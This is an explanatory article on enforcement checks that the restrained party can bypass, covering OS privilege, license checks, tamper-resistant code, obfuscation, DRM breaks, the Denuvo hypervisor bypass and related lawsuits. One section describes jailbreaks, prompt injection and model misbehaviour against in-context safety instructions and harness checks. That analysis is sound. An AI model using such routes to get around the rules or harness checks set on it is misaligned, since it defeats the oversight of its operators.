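# Unprivileged Enforcement in License Checks, DRM, Antivirus, Anti-Cheat and AI Safety Instructions

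## What it means for a check to lack privilege

Unprivileged enforcement means restraining software, or the person who uses it, with a check that the restrained party can read, alter or skip. A license check is the standard example. The program that refuses to start without a valid key runs on the customer's own computer, and the customer has the file that contains the check. Copy protection for films and music, antivirus programs and anti-cheat software have a similar weakness. So do many of the rules that developers give to artificial intelligence systems, since such a rule is often a sentence in the text the system reads, or a behavior trained into a model that anyone can download and retrain.

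"Privilege" has a narrow technical meaning here. A component's privilege level is whatever the layer beneath it lets it read, change and stop.

### How a processor and an operating system create privilege

Nothing in an instruction shows the processor whether a trustworthy person wrote it, so the hardware has to distinguish trusted code from other code. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, builds up a mechanism for this on a machine that several users share. It starts with a register, a small store inside the processor, that holds two numbers: the lowest memory address the current program may use, and how many locations beyond it the program may also use. Extra circuitry compares every memory reference with those numbers and blocks any outside the range.

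This alone protects nobody, because any program could load the register with numbers that give it more access. So the designers add a privileged state bit, and the hardware accepts new numbers only while that bit is on. Only one program, the supervisor, runs with the bit on. A user program can turn it on only with an instruction that in the same step passes control to the supervisor, at an entry point the designers chose in advance. A user program can therefore request a privileged service, but it never runs its own code with privilege.

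Modern systems still use this scheme in a more elaborate form. The supervisor is now the kernel, the operating system's fully privileged core, and ordinary programs run in a restricted mode called user mode. When a program needs the contents of a file, the kernel reads the disk for it and copies the bytes into the program's memory. The program cannot independently check whether they are the right bytes.

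This dependence makes deception possible. *SubVirt*, a 2006 paper on malicious software by King, Chen and colleagues, states the general rule that lower layers control upper layers because they implement the abstractions on which the upper layers depend. A kernel that an attacker has altered can leave a program off the list of running programs, and a security program in user mode that requests the list will find nothing wrong with it.

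The kernel is in the same position relative to whatever lies beneath it. A hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, is a thin layer of software that runs several operating systems on one computer and presents each with what looks like its own machine. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* describes the common arrangement, in which the hypervisor runs in the processor's most privileged mode and the guest kernels run in a less privileged one. When a guest kernel attempts a privileged operation, the hardware passes control to the hypervisor, which imitates the operation and supplies the result itself. Below the hypervisor is the firmware, the software that manufacturers store on the machine's chips. It runs before the operating system loads, and on ordinary PC processors it also has a special mode in which its code can suspend the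 kernel, run unseen and hand control back. Below the firmware is the hardware, which anyone with physical access to the machine can tamper with.

### The reference monitor and what it has to rest on

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then it had mostly kept outsiders away from the machine and cleared everyone inside to the highest level. That does nothing about a legitimate user who writes a program to seize control of the system. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that every reference by any program to any other program, data or device should pass through one mechanism, which compares it with a list of what that user may do. The idea is the reference monitor, and Anderson set three requirements for anything that implements it:

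- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can bypass it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson then compared a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system with the list. The hardware had a bounds register much like the one above. But user programs relied on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with bounds checking suspended, so the hardware check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. GCOS III also fell short on tampering, since a number of penetration exercises against it had already succeeded. Anderson thought every other commercial system of the day was open to similar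 criticism.

Anderson based the size requirement on the limits of testing. When a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown, because the testers may have missed something. Confidence has to come from examining the mechanism itself, which people can only do if it is small. Garfinkel and Rosenblum make the same point in favour of hypervisors, some of which had only about 30,000 lines of code.

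The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware, firmware and software. The word "trusted" can mislead, since it means only that a failure in one of these parts would break the guarantee. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) contrasts the trusted computing base with the much larger amount of machinery that can misbehave without affecting security. It adds that a fault in that machinery may cause the system to wrongly refuse access, but must never cause it to wrongly grant access.

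A security boundary is partly a promise by the maker to defend the separation between components and to repair it when someone finds a way across. Microsoft publishes a list of these boundaries for Windows. The list includes the boundary between the kernel and an ordinary user's programs, so a sufficiently serious way across it should get a security update. Microsoft explicitly excludes the boundary between an administrator and the main Windows kernel. It considers administrators part of the trusted computing base because they control the device's security and can switch its protections off. The owner of a home computer is usually its administrator, so Microsoft doesn't guarantee that a check in the ordinary Windows kernel is protected from the person who bought the machine. Microsoft does promise some protections against administrators, such as preventing them from exporting certain cryptographic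 keys, but these depend on isolation from the ordinary kernel.

### Four places to put a check

Suppose an archiving program deletes old files. Before each deletion, it calls a function that returns yes or no depending on whether the deletion is allowed. The function can be in any of four places.

A check inside the program is a function made up of a few instructions in the program's own file, which the computer copies into memory at launch. Anyone who can write to the file or to that memory can change the function's answer. They can also leave the function alone and change the later step at which the program acts on the answer, with the same effect. The user can do this, and on many systems so can any other software that runs with the user's rights. The advantage of putting the check here is that it can use all the information the program has about the file to be deleted and the reason for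 deleting it.

**Beside it, at equal privilege.** Now the function is a separate program under the same user account, and the archiver sends it a message. A bug in the archiver can no longer corrupt the check by accident, but the operating system gives both programs the same rights, so in many systems whoever controls one can deliberately stop or replace the other. The archiver can also delete a file without sending the message. Moving both programs into the kernel still leaves them with equal privilege. King and colleagues observe that when attackers and defenders both run in kernel mode, neither has a fundamental advantage, and the side that better anticipates the other will win.

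When the check sits beneath the archiver, the kernel holds the files, checks the rule before each deletion, and performs the deletion itself. Altering the archiver doesn't bypass the check, because the archiver can't delete anything by itself. Only someone who controls the kernel or a layer below it can change the result, and on most personal computers that means an administrator. However, the kernel has less context than the archiver, because it receives a request to delete a particular file without the reason for it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum faced a severe form of this problem when they moved an intrusion detector out of the operating system and attached it to a hypervisor. The detector could inspect only low-level data such as memory pages and registers, so they had to use their knowledge of the guest operating system to turn this data back into files and processes. An intruder who rearranged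 the guest's internal records could mislead part of the detector but couldn't tamper with it.

**On another machine.** The files sit on a server, which applies the rule and carries out the deletion. Someone who controls the local computer, even physically, can't override the server's decision. They can still misreport who is asking and why, unless the server can verify those claims, for example through remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of which software is running. The server's control is also limited to things it holds or does itself. If the restricted act takes place on the local machine, the owner can alter the program there to ignore the server's refusal, which is a serious limit for license checks.

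Where a check runs also affects what happens when it fails. Garfinkel and Rosenblum note that a monitor on the host or on the network usually fails open, meaning that if it crashes, the activity it was watching continues. A hypervisor can pause the whole guest until the monitor has restarted.

### Two adversaries

All of this depends on who is attacking. If the attacker is hostile code on a machine whose owner wants protection, the owner will give the defender high privileges, install updates and try to give the attacker nothing. In other cases the owner is the attacker, which the technical literature calls "man at the end". Rutgers University's course notes *Anti-Cheat Technology in Online Gaming* explain that people do not install malware on purpose, whereas cheaters install cheats willingly and will get past the system's protections to do so.

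*Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) describes attackers who have full control over both the software and the computer it runs on, and whose aims include stealing keys and breaking license checks. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) points out that most network attackers start with far less, perhaps only the ability to send requests to a web server. The computer's owner can privately inspect and change the program, on disk and in memory, for as long as it takes.

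The same kernel check can therefore be strong against malware that lacks administrator rights and weak against the owner. Anderson's scheme was not meant to stop the owner, because the Air Force owned its computers and wanted the checks to work. The scheme assumes that guards and locks protect the machine, that the system has reliably identified its users, and that the lines between the users and the system are secure. If the owner is the attacker, the machine is no longer physically protected, so the check can no longer be considered tamper-proof. The remaining options are to move the check to another machine or into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

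### Detection, delay and deterrence

A check that cannot prevent something may still be worth having. Saltzer and Schroeder refused to apply the word "protection" to features that only prevent mistakes, so they classed one of IBM's widely used operating systems as unprotected. But they conceded that such features can provide enough control that any breach is likely to be deliberate. That may be most of what someone needs to stop honest users from copying a program by accident.

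How long a check delays an attacker depends on the effort needed to get round it compared with the attacker's resources, which Saltzer and Schroeder call the "work factor". There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough to stop a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in less than half a second. Few mechanisms allow such a calculation, because attackers usually look for a mistake in the implementation rather than try every possibility, and nobody can reliably predict how long that search will take.

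Designers of software that must run on a hostile owner's machine mostly accept that they can't stop every attack. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* states that the protections it covers aim only to make attacks slow and expensive enough to be a poor investment, not to stop them completely. On this view, the best result is deterrence, where an attacker who sees or suspects the protection never starts. This works on attackers motivated by money, but it should be much less effective against someone who enjoys the puzzle.

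Detection looks like the most promising of the three, but break-ins are harder to notice on a computer than on a physical object. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but will wreck the cabinet, and the next user will notice. Computers seldom suffer visible damage, and an attacker with enough access can repair the records that would have revealed the intrusion. An unprivileged check can detect tampering dependably only if its evidence reaches a place the attacker does not control before the attacker disables the check.

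Microsoft classifies protections of this kind as "defense-in-depth" features, which help but have limits by design. One example is the Windows consent prompt that appears before a system-wide change. By default, Microsoft does not issue security updates for bypasses of these features.

### Language models and agents

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a continuation. The context window is the stretch of tokens it can work with at one time. In a typical product, that stretch begins with a system prompt, in which a developer or provider sets the model's task and rules. The user's messages come after it, along with any documents or web pages the task requires. Message roles (system, developer, user, tool) label where each piece came from.

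No mechanism comparable to the privileged state bit enforces these labels, although they look like privilege levels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) stresses that models process trusted and untrusted material together as a single stream of tokens. An operating system can use hardware to mark a region of memory as data that the processor must not execute, but a context window has no such marking. Developers train models to give some roles priority over others, but this training produces only a tendency in the model's behaviour.

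An agent is a model with the means to act, for instance by running commands or sending email. The model only emits text. The harness, the ordinary software around it, assembles its input, reads its output and carries out the actions. Suppose an agent does the archiver's job. A developer can write "never delete a file without permission" in the system prompt, which is an in-context safety instruction. The check is then inside the model it restrains, and it is weaker than the archiver's check because no separate function returns an answer. The same computation that proposes a deletion also has to apply the rule. The developer can instead put the check in the harness, which then blocks unauthorized deletions whatever the model outputs. That check is beneath the model as long as the agent has no other way to reach the files and no tool that can edit the harness.

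The same two adversaries appear here in somewhat different forms. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose input gets a model to do something its provider has prohibited. A user of a hosted service controls only the input, but someone who has downloaded the model controls everything and is an owner as attacker in the full sense. In prompt injection, the user is the victim of an outsider who hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds a case with no real counterpart in a license check, in which the model takes a prohibited action because of its own errors or misaligned objectives, without an outside attacker. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted and possibly hostile component, the way an operating system treats any program in user mode.

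## License checks and programs that check themselves

A license check tests whether the person running a program has paid for it. *Protecting Software Code By Guards* (Chang and Atallah, 2001) describes a typical program that asks for a registration number, puts it through a long and deliberately obscure calculation, and compares the result with what a genuine number would give. The check ends in one instruction, a conditional branch, which sends the processor either to the product or to a refusal message.

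The customer has the file and can change the branch so that both answers lead to the product, even if the calculation is good enough that nobody could work out a valid registration number. Chang and Atallah call the branch a single point of failure. Stronger cryptography in front of it protects only the registration number, which a customer who has changed the branch doesn't need.

Only one person has to manage this, because that person can pass the altered copy to any number of people who lack the skill. The seller therefore has to stop the most capable customer, not just the average one. Chang and Atallah accept that a determined attacker will eventually succeed, if only by analysing the program and rewriting it from scratch. But many developers need only a limited time to sell a new release, and protection that lasts that long can be worthwhile.

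### Hardware keys and obfuscation

A dongle is a small device that must be plugged into the computer for the program to run. Unlike a registration number, it is hard to copy, so a customer can't easily share it with friends. But the program still has to send the dongle a query and branch on the reply. Chang and Atallah note that attackers can often intercept and modify the traffic between the two. An attacker can also still change the branch in the program. Customers usually needed a different dongle for each product.

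A better design moves some of the product's work into the device. A smart card has its own processor and storage, so it can do a calculation the product needs and return only the result. Changing a branch in the code on the computer doesn't supply that calculation. But the smart cards of 2001 had room for only small fragments of a program. Secure coprocessors could run whole programs and keep the code encrypted outside the chip, but Chang and Atallah doubted that they were worth the cost for home users.

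Obfuscation needs no extra hardware. It rewrites a program to do the same thing in a way that is much harder to follow, so the important branch is harder to find. In an informal essay, Barak, a computer scientist who worked on the theory of obfuscation, describes commercial practice as a cycle in which someone builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, someone else breaks it, and the builder tries again. Barak attributes this cycle to the lack of an exact statement of what these products were supposed to guarantee. Months of testing don't make up for the lack of such a statement, for much the same reason that Anderson distrusted penetration tests.

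### Code that verifies code

A program can check itself for alterations made by customers. Aucsmith (1996), in *Tamper Resistant Software*, gave an early and influential design for such a program. Aucsmith accepted that the design could at most make attacks by the machine's owner a poor investment. It was meant to resist attackers until they used specialised hardware, such as equipment that records the signals between chips, which Aucsmith thought was adequate protection for products of low to medium value.

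Aucsmith's central component is a small block of code inside the application, called an integrity verification kernel (unrelated to the operating system's kernel). It computes a digital signature over the application's code and compares it with the correct value. The block has to contain a secret, because otherwise the owner could replace it with a few instructions that always report success. The secret is a cryptographic key, broken into pieces and scattered through the block. The block decrypts and re-encrypts parts of itself as it runs, so that most of it is encrypted at any moment. Each installation gets a different version, so an attack developed for one copy shouldn't work on the next. The blocks also check one another through a shared program that every protected application uses.

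Chang and Atallah divide the job of protecting a program among many small pieces of code, which they call guards. Some guards compute a checksum, a number derived from all the bytes in a stretch of code, and react if it differs from the expected value. Others overwrite a stretch of code with a clean copy just before it runs. In one of their examples, one guard repairs a sensitive piece of code, two others then checksum it, and a fourth repairs one of those two. If the guards protect one another in a closed circle, an attacker has to disable all of them at the same time. A guard that finds a change can also delay its reaction and crash the program much later, when the reason is no longer obvious.

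Chang and Atallah fitted 144 guards, averaging 78 bytes each, into a 380-kilobyte video converter without making the file any larger. An attacker now had to find and understand a network of guards instead of finding a single branch.

### Reading code and running code

Every guard assumes that the bytes it reads at a memory address are the instructions the processor will run from that address. If D(x) is what a program gets when it reads address x as data, and I(x) is what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from x, then checksumming assumes that D(x) = I(x). *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) identified this assumption and showed that it is false on common processors.

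Modern processors handle reading memory as data separately from fetching instructions to run, partly for speed and partly for security. The operating system controls which physical memory a program's addresses refer to, so someone who controls the operating system can make the same address lead to different memory for each kind of access. The guards then read the original code while the processor runs an altered version, and every checksum is correct.

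Adding guards doesn't help, because the attacker never has to find them. Wurster and colleagues point out that the same changes to the operating system work against any program protected in this way, so an attacker has to write them only once for each system. An older approach ran the program inside an emulator, which imitates the processor in software, but emulators are slow. The 2005 method had almost no effect on speed. Its first version covered two families of processor, including the one in most PCs. *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), a journal paper published the same year, extended the result to most general-purpose processors.

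Because lower layers control the ones above them, the protected program can't inspect the operating system's records of where its memory really is. It can look for side effects of a particular attack, but Wurster and colleagues expect attackers to have the advantage because they can change their methods faster than a seller can update software already on customers' machines.

Within months, Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger (2005) replied in *Strengthening software self-checksumming via self-modifying code*, proposing that a program should change some of its own instructions as it runs. If a change appears when the program reads its code but has no effect when it runs, or the reverse, the program is reading a different copy of the code from the one it is running. This is an improvement, although an attacker who tolerates the loss of speed can still use an emulator to keep the two consistent.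 Wurster and colleagues had already noted that a program could avoid their attack by checking the intermediate results of its calculations instead of its code. Such checks are hard to add to existing software or slow it down considerably.

### What a program can hide

Self-checking and obfuscation both depend on the attacker failing to understand the program. An ideal obfuscator would guarantee this by turning any program into a "virtual black box", so that anyone holding the code could not efficiently learn anything from it beyond what they could learn by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010, first presented in 2001) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can do this for every program.

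The main idea uses two programs and two long random secrets, *a* and *b*. The first program outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and zero otherwise. Someone who can only submit inputs to these programs will almost certainly see only zeros, since with 128-bit secrets each guess at *a* has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being right. Someone who has the code of the first program, however scrambled, can give it to the second and get a 1. They can therefore learn something from the code that they couldn't learn by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs.

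Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program and strengthened the result. They constructed a family of programs for which anyone with any version that computes the same function can efficiently recover the original source code, although someone with only black-box access learns practically nothing about it. The proof holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time. They also constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure by the usual definitions, but anyone who holds a program that uses the secret key can recover it.

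The paper acknowledges that these examples are contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that any particular commercial program is impossible to obfuscate. Researchers have found ways to obfuscate some very simple functions, including ones that output 1 for a single secret input and 0 for everything else. A test for a correct registration number is such a function. But Goldwasser and Kalai argue in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that most programs of interest are unlikely to be obfuscatable once the attacker may also have some related information.

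Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of the two an obfuscated version came from. For years it was unclear whether this was possible, but Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to do it under four assumptions that cryptographers consider reasonable.

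Obfuscation remains far too slow to use. Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) estimates that the running time of the more rigorous schemes grows faster than the tenth power of a security parameter that is normally at least 100, which means more than 10²⁰ steps. In *Diamond iO* (2025), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park made one stage at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster by their own estimate, but another stage still takes up most of the computation, and they describe the field as far from practical. Buterin's follow-up, *Obfuscation (Part II)*, suggests that this newer approach is perhaps a few optimizations away from its first few uses, though it relies on less tested assumptions.

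Even a fast version wouldn't protect license checks. A program with a check computes a different function from the same program without one, so the guarantee doesn't cover the comparison the seller cares about. Suppose a seller could obfuscate a whole product so well that nobody could use it without a valid number. A paying customer could still give someone else the number and a copy of the program, since, as Buterin points out, an obfuscated program can't prevent copying. The seller might tie the number to one computer, but the program can identify that computer only from data the computer supplies, and the owner of a second computer can make it supply the same data. The program also can't count how often someone has used it, because the owner can always go back to an earlier copy.

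### Moving part of the product to the seller

With online activation, the program sends its registration number to the seller's server, which records how many computers have used the number and refuses it once there are too many. This deals with casual sharing, which no check on an isolated computer can reliably prevent. It does little against customers who alter the program, since they can still change the branch that acts on the server's answer.

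Microsoft introduced activation for retail copies of Windows XP in 2001 but exempted the editions it sold to large organisations, and keys for those editions soon circulated widely. It is hard to tell how many extra sales activation produces, because people who use a copy they didn't pay for wouldn't necessarily have bought one.

The seller also has to decide what happens when the server doesn't answer. If the program runs anyway, a customer can avoid the check by staying offline. If it doesn't run, every fault locks out paying customers. Microsoft chose to let Windows run in its later system for checking copies, but in August 2007 an error made the servers actively reject genuine copies for most of a day. Microsoft counted fewer than 12,000 affected computers. Activation servers also cost money for as long as anyone might reinstall the product. About seven years after releasing its Creative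 Suite 2 design programs, Adobe retired their activation servers and gave existing customers versions that didn't need them.

A stronger approach is to keep part of the product on the server and send customers only its results. A customer who alters the local program still doesn't have the part on the server. Wurster and colleagues list a trusted remote server among the few alternatives to self-checking, although they thought it unappealing in 2005 because many computers weren't always connected. A hosted AI model is protected in the same way, whereas users who download a model also receive its safeguards and can alter them. Films and music are harder to withhold because the customer has to receive the whole work to enjoy it.

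When part of a program runs only on the vendor's server, the strength of the protection depends on how hard that part is to replace. Electronic Arts released the city-building game *SimCity* in March 2013. The game required a constant internet connection, and its studio, Maxis, said that the servers did a significant share of the computation. The servers were overloaded in the first days, so many buyers couldn't play. Players soon showed that the game could run for long periods without a connection, and Maxis released an offline mode a year later.

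If the server holds something essential, the product works only as long as the seller keeps the server running. Ubisoft's racing game *The Crew*, released in 2014, needed the company's servers even for solo play. Ubisoft shut them down in March 2024, and the copies people had bought stopped working.

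## Digital rights management

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what customers can do with the films, music, books and games they pay for. A film studio can't keep part of a film on its own server, as Ubisoft did with part of *The Crew*, because the customer wants to see all of it. DRM usually starts with encryption. The publisher encrypts the work and gives keys only to approved players, which may be devices or programs.

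Encryption normally stops a third party from reading a message between two people. In DRM, the customer is both the recipient and the person the publisher wants to stop from copying the work. The player has to hold a key and decode the work on equipment the customer owns. The customer can look for the key, copy the decoded work, or record what comes out of the screen and speakers. A stronger cipher prevents none of this, so designers have mostly worked on hiding the key better and limiting the damage once someone finds it.

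### DVDs and a secret nobody could replace

The film and electronics industries adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) for DVDs in 1996. Player makers received player keys from a set of about 400. Each disc had its own disc key, and the publisher encrypted it separately under every player key and stored the encrypted copies on the disc. A player used its own key to recover the disc key, which unlocked further keys for the film. The makers' licenses required them to keep the keys and the cipher's design secret.

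In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people who stayed anonymous released a program that decrypted DVDs. It used a key from a software player whose maker had hidden the key poorly. In theory the industry could have left that key's entry off future discs. But then new films would not have played for anyone who had bought the same player, and the key would still have worked on discs already sold.

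Even that option lost its value within weeks, when other people showed that flaws in the CSS cipher let an ordinary PC find a disc key without any player key. CSS keys were 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion of them, and the flaws made the search far shorter than trying them all. Only a new cipher would have helped, but the DVD players people already owned couldn't have used one. The studios kept selling DVDs with CSS, which still stopped customers from simply copying the files.

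### Blu-ray and keys that publishers can withdraw

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), introduced in 2006 for Blu-ray and HD DVD, uses a published cipher with 128-bit keys. Its main improvement is that the licensing body can revoke one player's keys without affecting other players.

Each disc carries a table that contains several encrypted copies of one number, the media key. Every player except those that have been revoked can decrypt one of these copies and use it to work out the film's keys. Keeping the table small is difficult, because giving every player in the world its own entry would take a billion entries or more.

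AACS builds on a method that Dalit Naor, Moni Naor and Jeff Lotspiech published in 2001. The method places players at the tips of a tree that splits in two at every level. It assigns a key to each group that consists of all players below one point in the tree except those below a lower point. A player can derive the keys only of groups it belongs to. With eight players, revoking player 3 takes one entry, for everyone except 3. Revoking 3 and 6 takes two entries, one for players 1 to 4 except 3 and one for players 5 to 8 except 6.

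Revoking *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries. If there are *N* players, each must store ½(log₂*N*)² + ½log₂*N* + 1 secret values. With about a billion players (2³⁰), each stores 466 values, and revoking a thousand players takes at most 1,999 entries.

By early 2007 people had extracted AACS keys from software players on PCs, and one key spread across the web faster than lawyers could get it taken down. In April the licensing body withdrew the keys of a popular software player, so its customers had to install an update to keep watching high-definition discs. Discs with the new table went on sale in May, and a key that opened them was public by about then.

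Revocation let publishers lock new discs again after each leak, which they could not do with CSS. Discs already in the shops still had the old table, so they stayed unlocked permanently. To revoke a key, the licensing body also has to know which player it came from, and people who sell copying software have good reason to keep that secret.

### Streaming services and graded trust

With streaming, the player requests a key when someone wants to watch, so the service doesn't have to put its keys on a disc years in advance. The server can also take into account what kind of device is making the request.

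Widevine, Google's DRM system for Android devices, the Chrome browser and many televisions, sorts devices into three levels. L1 devices, the highest level, decrypt and process video in protected hardware that the main operating system can't access. L2 devices use protected hardware only for the cryptography. L3 devices do everything in ordinary software, where the owner can inspect it. Many services reserve their best picture quality for L1 devices and send L3 devices a lower resolution. If a service encrypts each resolution with a different key, a key taken from an L3 device won't decrypt the 4K version.

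Researchers have publicly broken L3 more than once. Because devices are graded by security level, a service that expects L3 to be broken can send L3 devices only lower-quality video. This helps less when someone extracts a film from an L1 device, because the highest-quality copy can then be shared.

The video also has to get from the protected hardware to the screen. A separate system called HDCP encrypts it on the cable, but in 2010 the master key from which all HDCP device keys derive became public. Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed the key was genuine. Revoking individual device keys is little use after that, because anyone with the master key can generate new ones. A customer can also record the screen with a camera, with some loss of quality.

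### One break serves all

In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other engineers at Microsoft, which itself sold DRM, made a more general objection. Their term "darknet" covers all the networks and technologies people use to share digital content, including file-sharing services, copied discs and passwords sent by email. They assumed that some users will always get a widely sold work into a form they can copy, that users will copy what they want if they can, and that fast connections link users.

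The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten summarised the argument in three steps on his blog, Freedom to Tinker (2002). Nobody can stop file sharing as long as people want to share files. Where file sharing is widespread, copy protection has to be perfect, because one unprotected copy is enough for everyone who wants it. And there is little hope of making protection strong enough to stop everyone from extracting a copy.

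DRM, like license checks, has the "one break serves all" property, meaning that once one person breaks the protection, everyone else can benefit without repeating the work. Individual keys and revocation can stop an attack on one player from working on the next. They have no effect on a film that someone has already extracted, because the copy no longer contains a check and will play on anything.

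The engineers also considered attacking the darknet itself. *Microsoft examines the Darknet* reported at the time that they had identified weak points in most file-sharing networks, such as global indexes, but thought that attempts to shut the networks down would probably fail. They advised competing with the darknet on price and convenience, and warned that more security could even hurt sales by making the legal version worse than the pirated one.

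"Perfect" is too strict a standard, though. People still have to find a pirated copy and trust that it contains no malware. The argument also concerns whether a copy will eventually appear, and hardly addresses when. For a product that earns much of its money within weeks of release, a late copy does much less damage than an early one.

### Denuvo and the price of a few weeks

Denuvo Anti-Tamper, a product of the Austrian company Denuvo and its owner Irdeto, protects PC games by tying each installed game to a particular computer through online activation and obfuscating the code that checks the result. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, it installs no drivers and runs in user mode like any other application, so it has no privilege over the player's system.

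Denuvo has nevertheless held out much longer than most such protections. According to Tom's Hardware's history, crackers, the people who remove copy protection, took about a month to defeat the first version in 2014. The next version lasted about a year and a half. In 2017 crackers were again releasing cracked copies of games on the day the games came out, but after further updates Denuvo had its best period between 2020 and 2025. Apparently only two people were working on cracking it in those years, and most protected games stayed uncracked.

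William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, used these uneven results to estimate what the delay is worth. The sample was 86 Denuvo games on Steam, which, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, were released between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Volckmann compared Denuvo games that crackers broke at different times, because publishers pay for Denuvo on the games they expect to sell well, which would make a comparison with unprotected games misleading. The method treats the date of the crack as random. If it is, sales of games not yet cracked show how the cracked ones would have sold without the crack.

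Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* estimates that a game loses 20% of its revenue if it is cracked in the first week, 5% if it is cracked after six weeks, and close to nothing if it is cracked after week twelve. It puts the overall average loss at 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

The main weakness is the sales data. Volckmann didn't have publishers' accounts, so the study estimates sales from Steam reviews and player counts. If a crack changes how many buyers leave reviews, the estimate will be wrong. Crackers may also target the games people most want to play first, in which case the date of the crack isn't random. And since every game in the sample had Denuvo, the study can't measure the sales publishers lose when some customers refuse to buy games that use it.

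Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the darknet argument. A protection that crackers will probably defeat can protect a fifth of a game's revenue if it lasts three months. Volckmann saw "little justification" for using Denuvo beyond that point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*, and some publishers do remove it.

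### Denuvo in 2026

The delay mostly disappeared in the winter of 2025–26. In December 2025 a group of crackers demonstrated a bypass that leaves the game's code largely intact and runs a hypervisor underneath Windows. When Denuvo queries the system, the hypervisor returns false results. This is an example of King and colleagues' rule that lower layers control upper ones, and a program in user mode cannot reliably detect the hypervisor.

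By spring, every Denuvo game except those for virtual-reality headsets had been cracked or bypassed, according to a cracking forum report relayed in PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. The protection on Capcom's *Pragmata* was defeated two days before the game's official release. Irdeto promised updates but said it would not move Denuvo below the operating system to counter the hypervisor.

To use the bypass, people have to switch off some of Windows's own protections and give software from strangers complete control of the computer. Some players won't do that, so the 20% estimate, which comes from ordinary cracks, may not apply to games that have only been bypassed.

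One response was to check with the server more often. VGC's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM* describes reports that some games published by 2K now need a new authorization every 14 days. It also repeats the view that the bypass can't defeat this check because the authorization comes from Denuvo's real servers. That view is probably too optimistic because, as with other online activation, the program that acts on the server's response is still on the player's machine.

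Paying customers bear the inconvenience of DRM. Notebookcheck notes that many players could previously stay offline for months if they didn't change their hardware. Some *Pragmata* players on Linux hit a five-machine limit because each new version of their compatibility software counted as another computer.

Meanwhile an anonymous cracker known as voices38 went on removing Denuvo's checks from the games themselves, which doesn't require anyone to weaken Windows. On one day in September 2026, five of these cracks came out. Denuvo went to court that month.

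### Enforcement by law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans supplying tools that defeat either these access controls or measures against copying. A court can apply these rules whatever privilege the DRM check has on the customer's machine, but it needs an identifiable defendant within its jurisdiction.

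The measure doesn't have to be strong. In 2000 a federal court in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from distributing the DVD decryption program. The judge held that CSS counted as an "effective" measure because it controlled access in its ordinary operation, rejecting the defendants' objection that it was too weak. In 2009, ten years after CSS was broken, film studios still used it to stop the company RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a hard disk. Courts in other countries could rule differently, as a Norwegian court did when it acquitted Johansen in 2003.

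Denuvo's suit depends on another DMCA provision, which lets anyone harmed by circumvention sue. As Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, the company can't sue for copyright infringement because it doesn't own the copyright in any of the 26 games it lists. Denuvo wants damages and an order covering all past and future games. Van der Sar points out that even a judgment against an absent defendant would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed.

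The threat seems to have had some effect. In late September, TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* reported that the group had closed after a member raised concerns about legal action. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) quoted voices38 as responding, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

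To find out whom it was suing, Denuvo drew up 46 requests for data from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. The judge questioned why it needed so much private information to identify one person. Frank (2026) reports in *Denuvo gegen Voices38* that the court approved a reduced set of nine requests on 16 October, while voices38 announced cracks for two more games.

### Exemptions and objections

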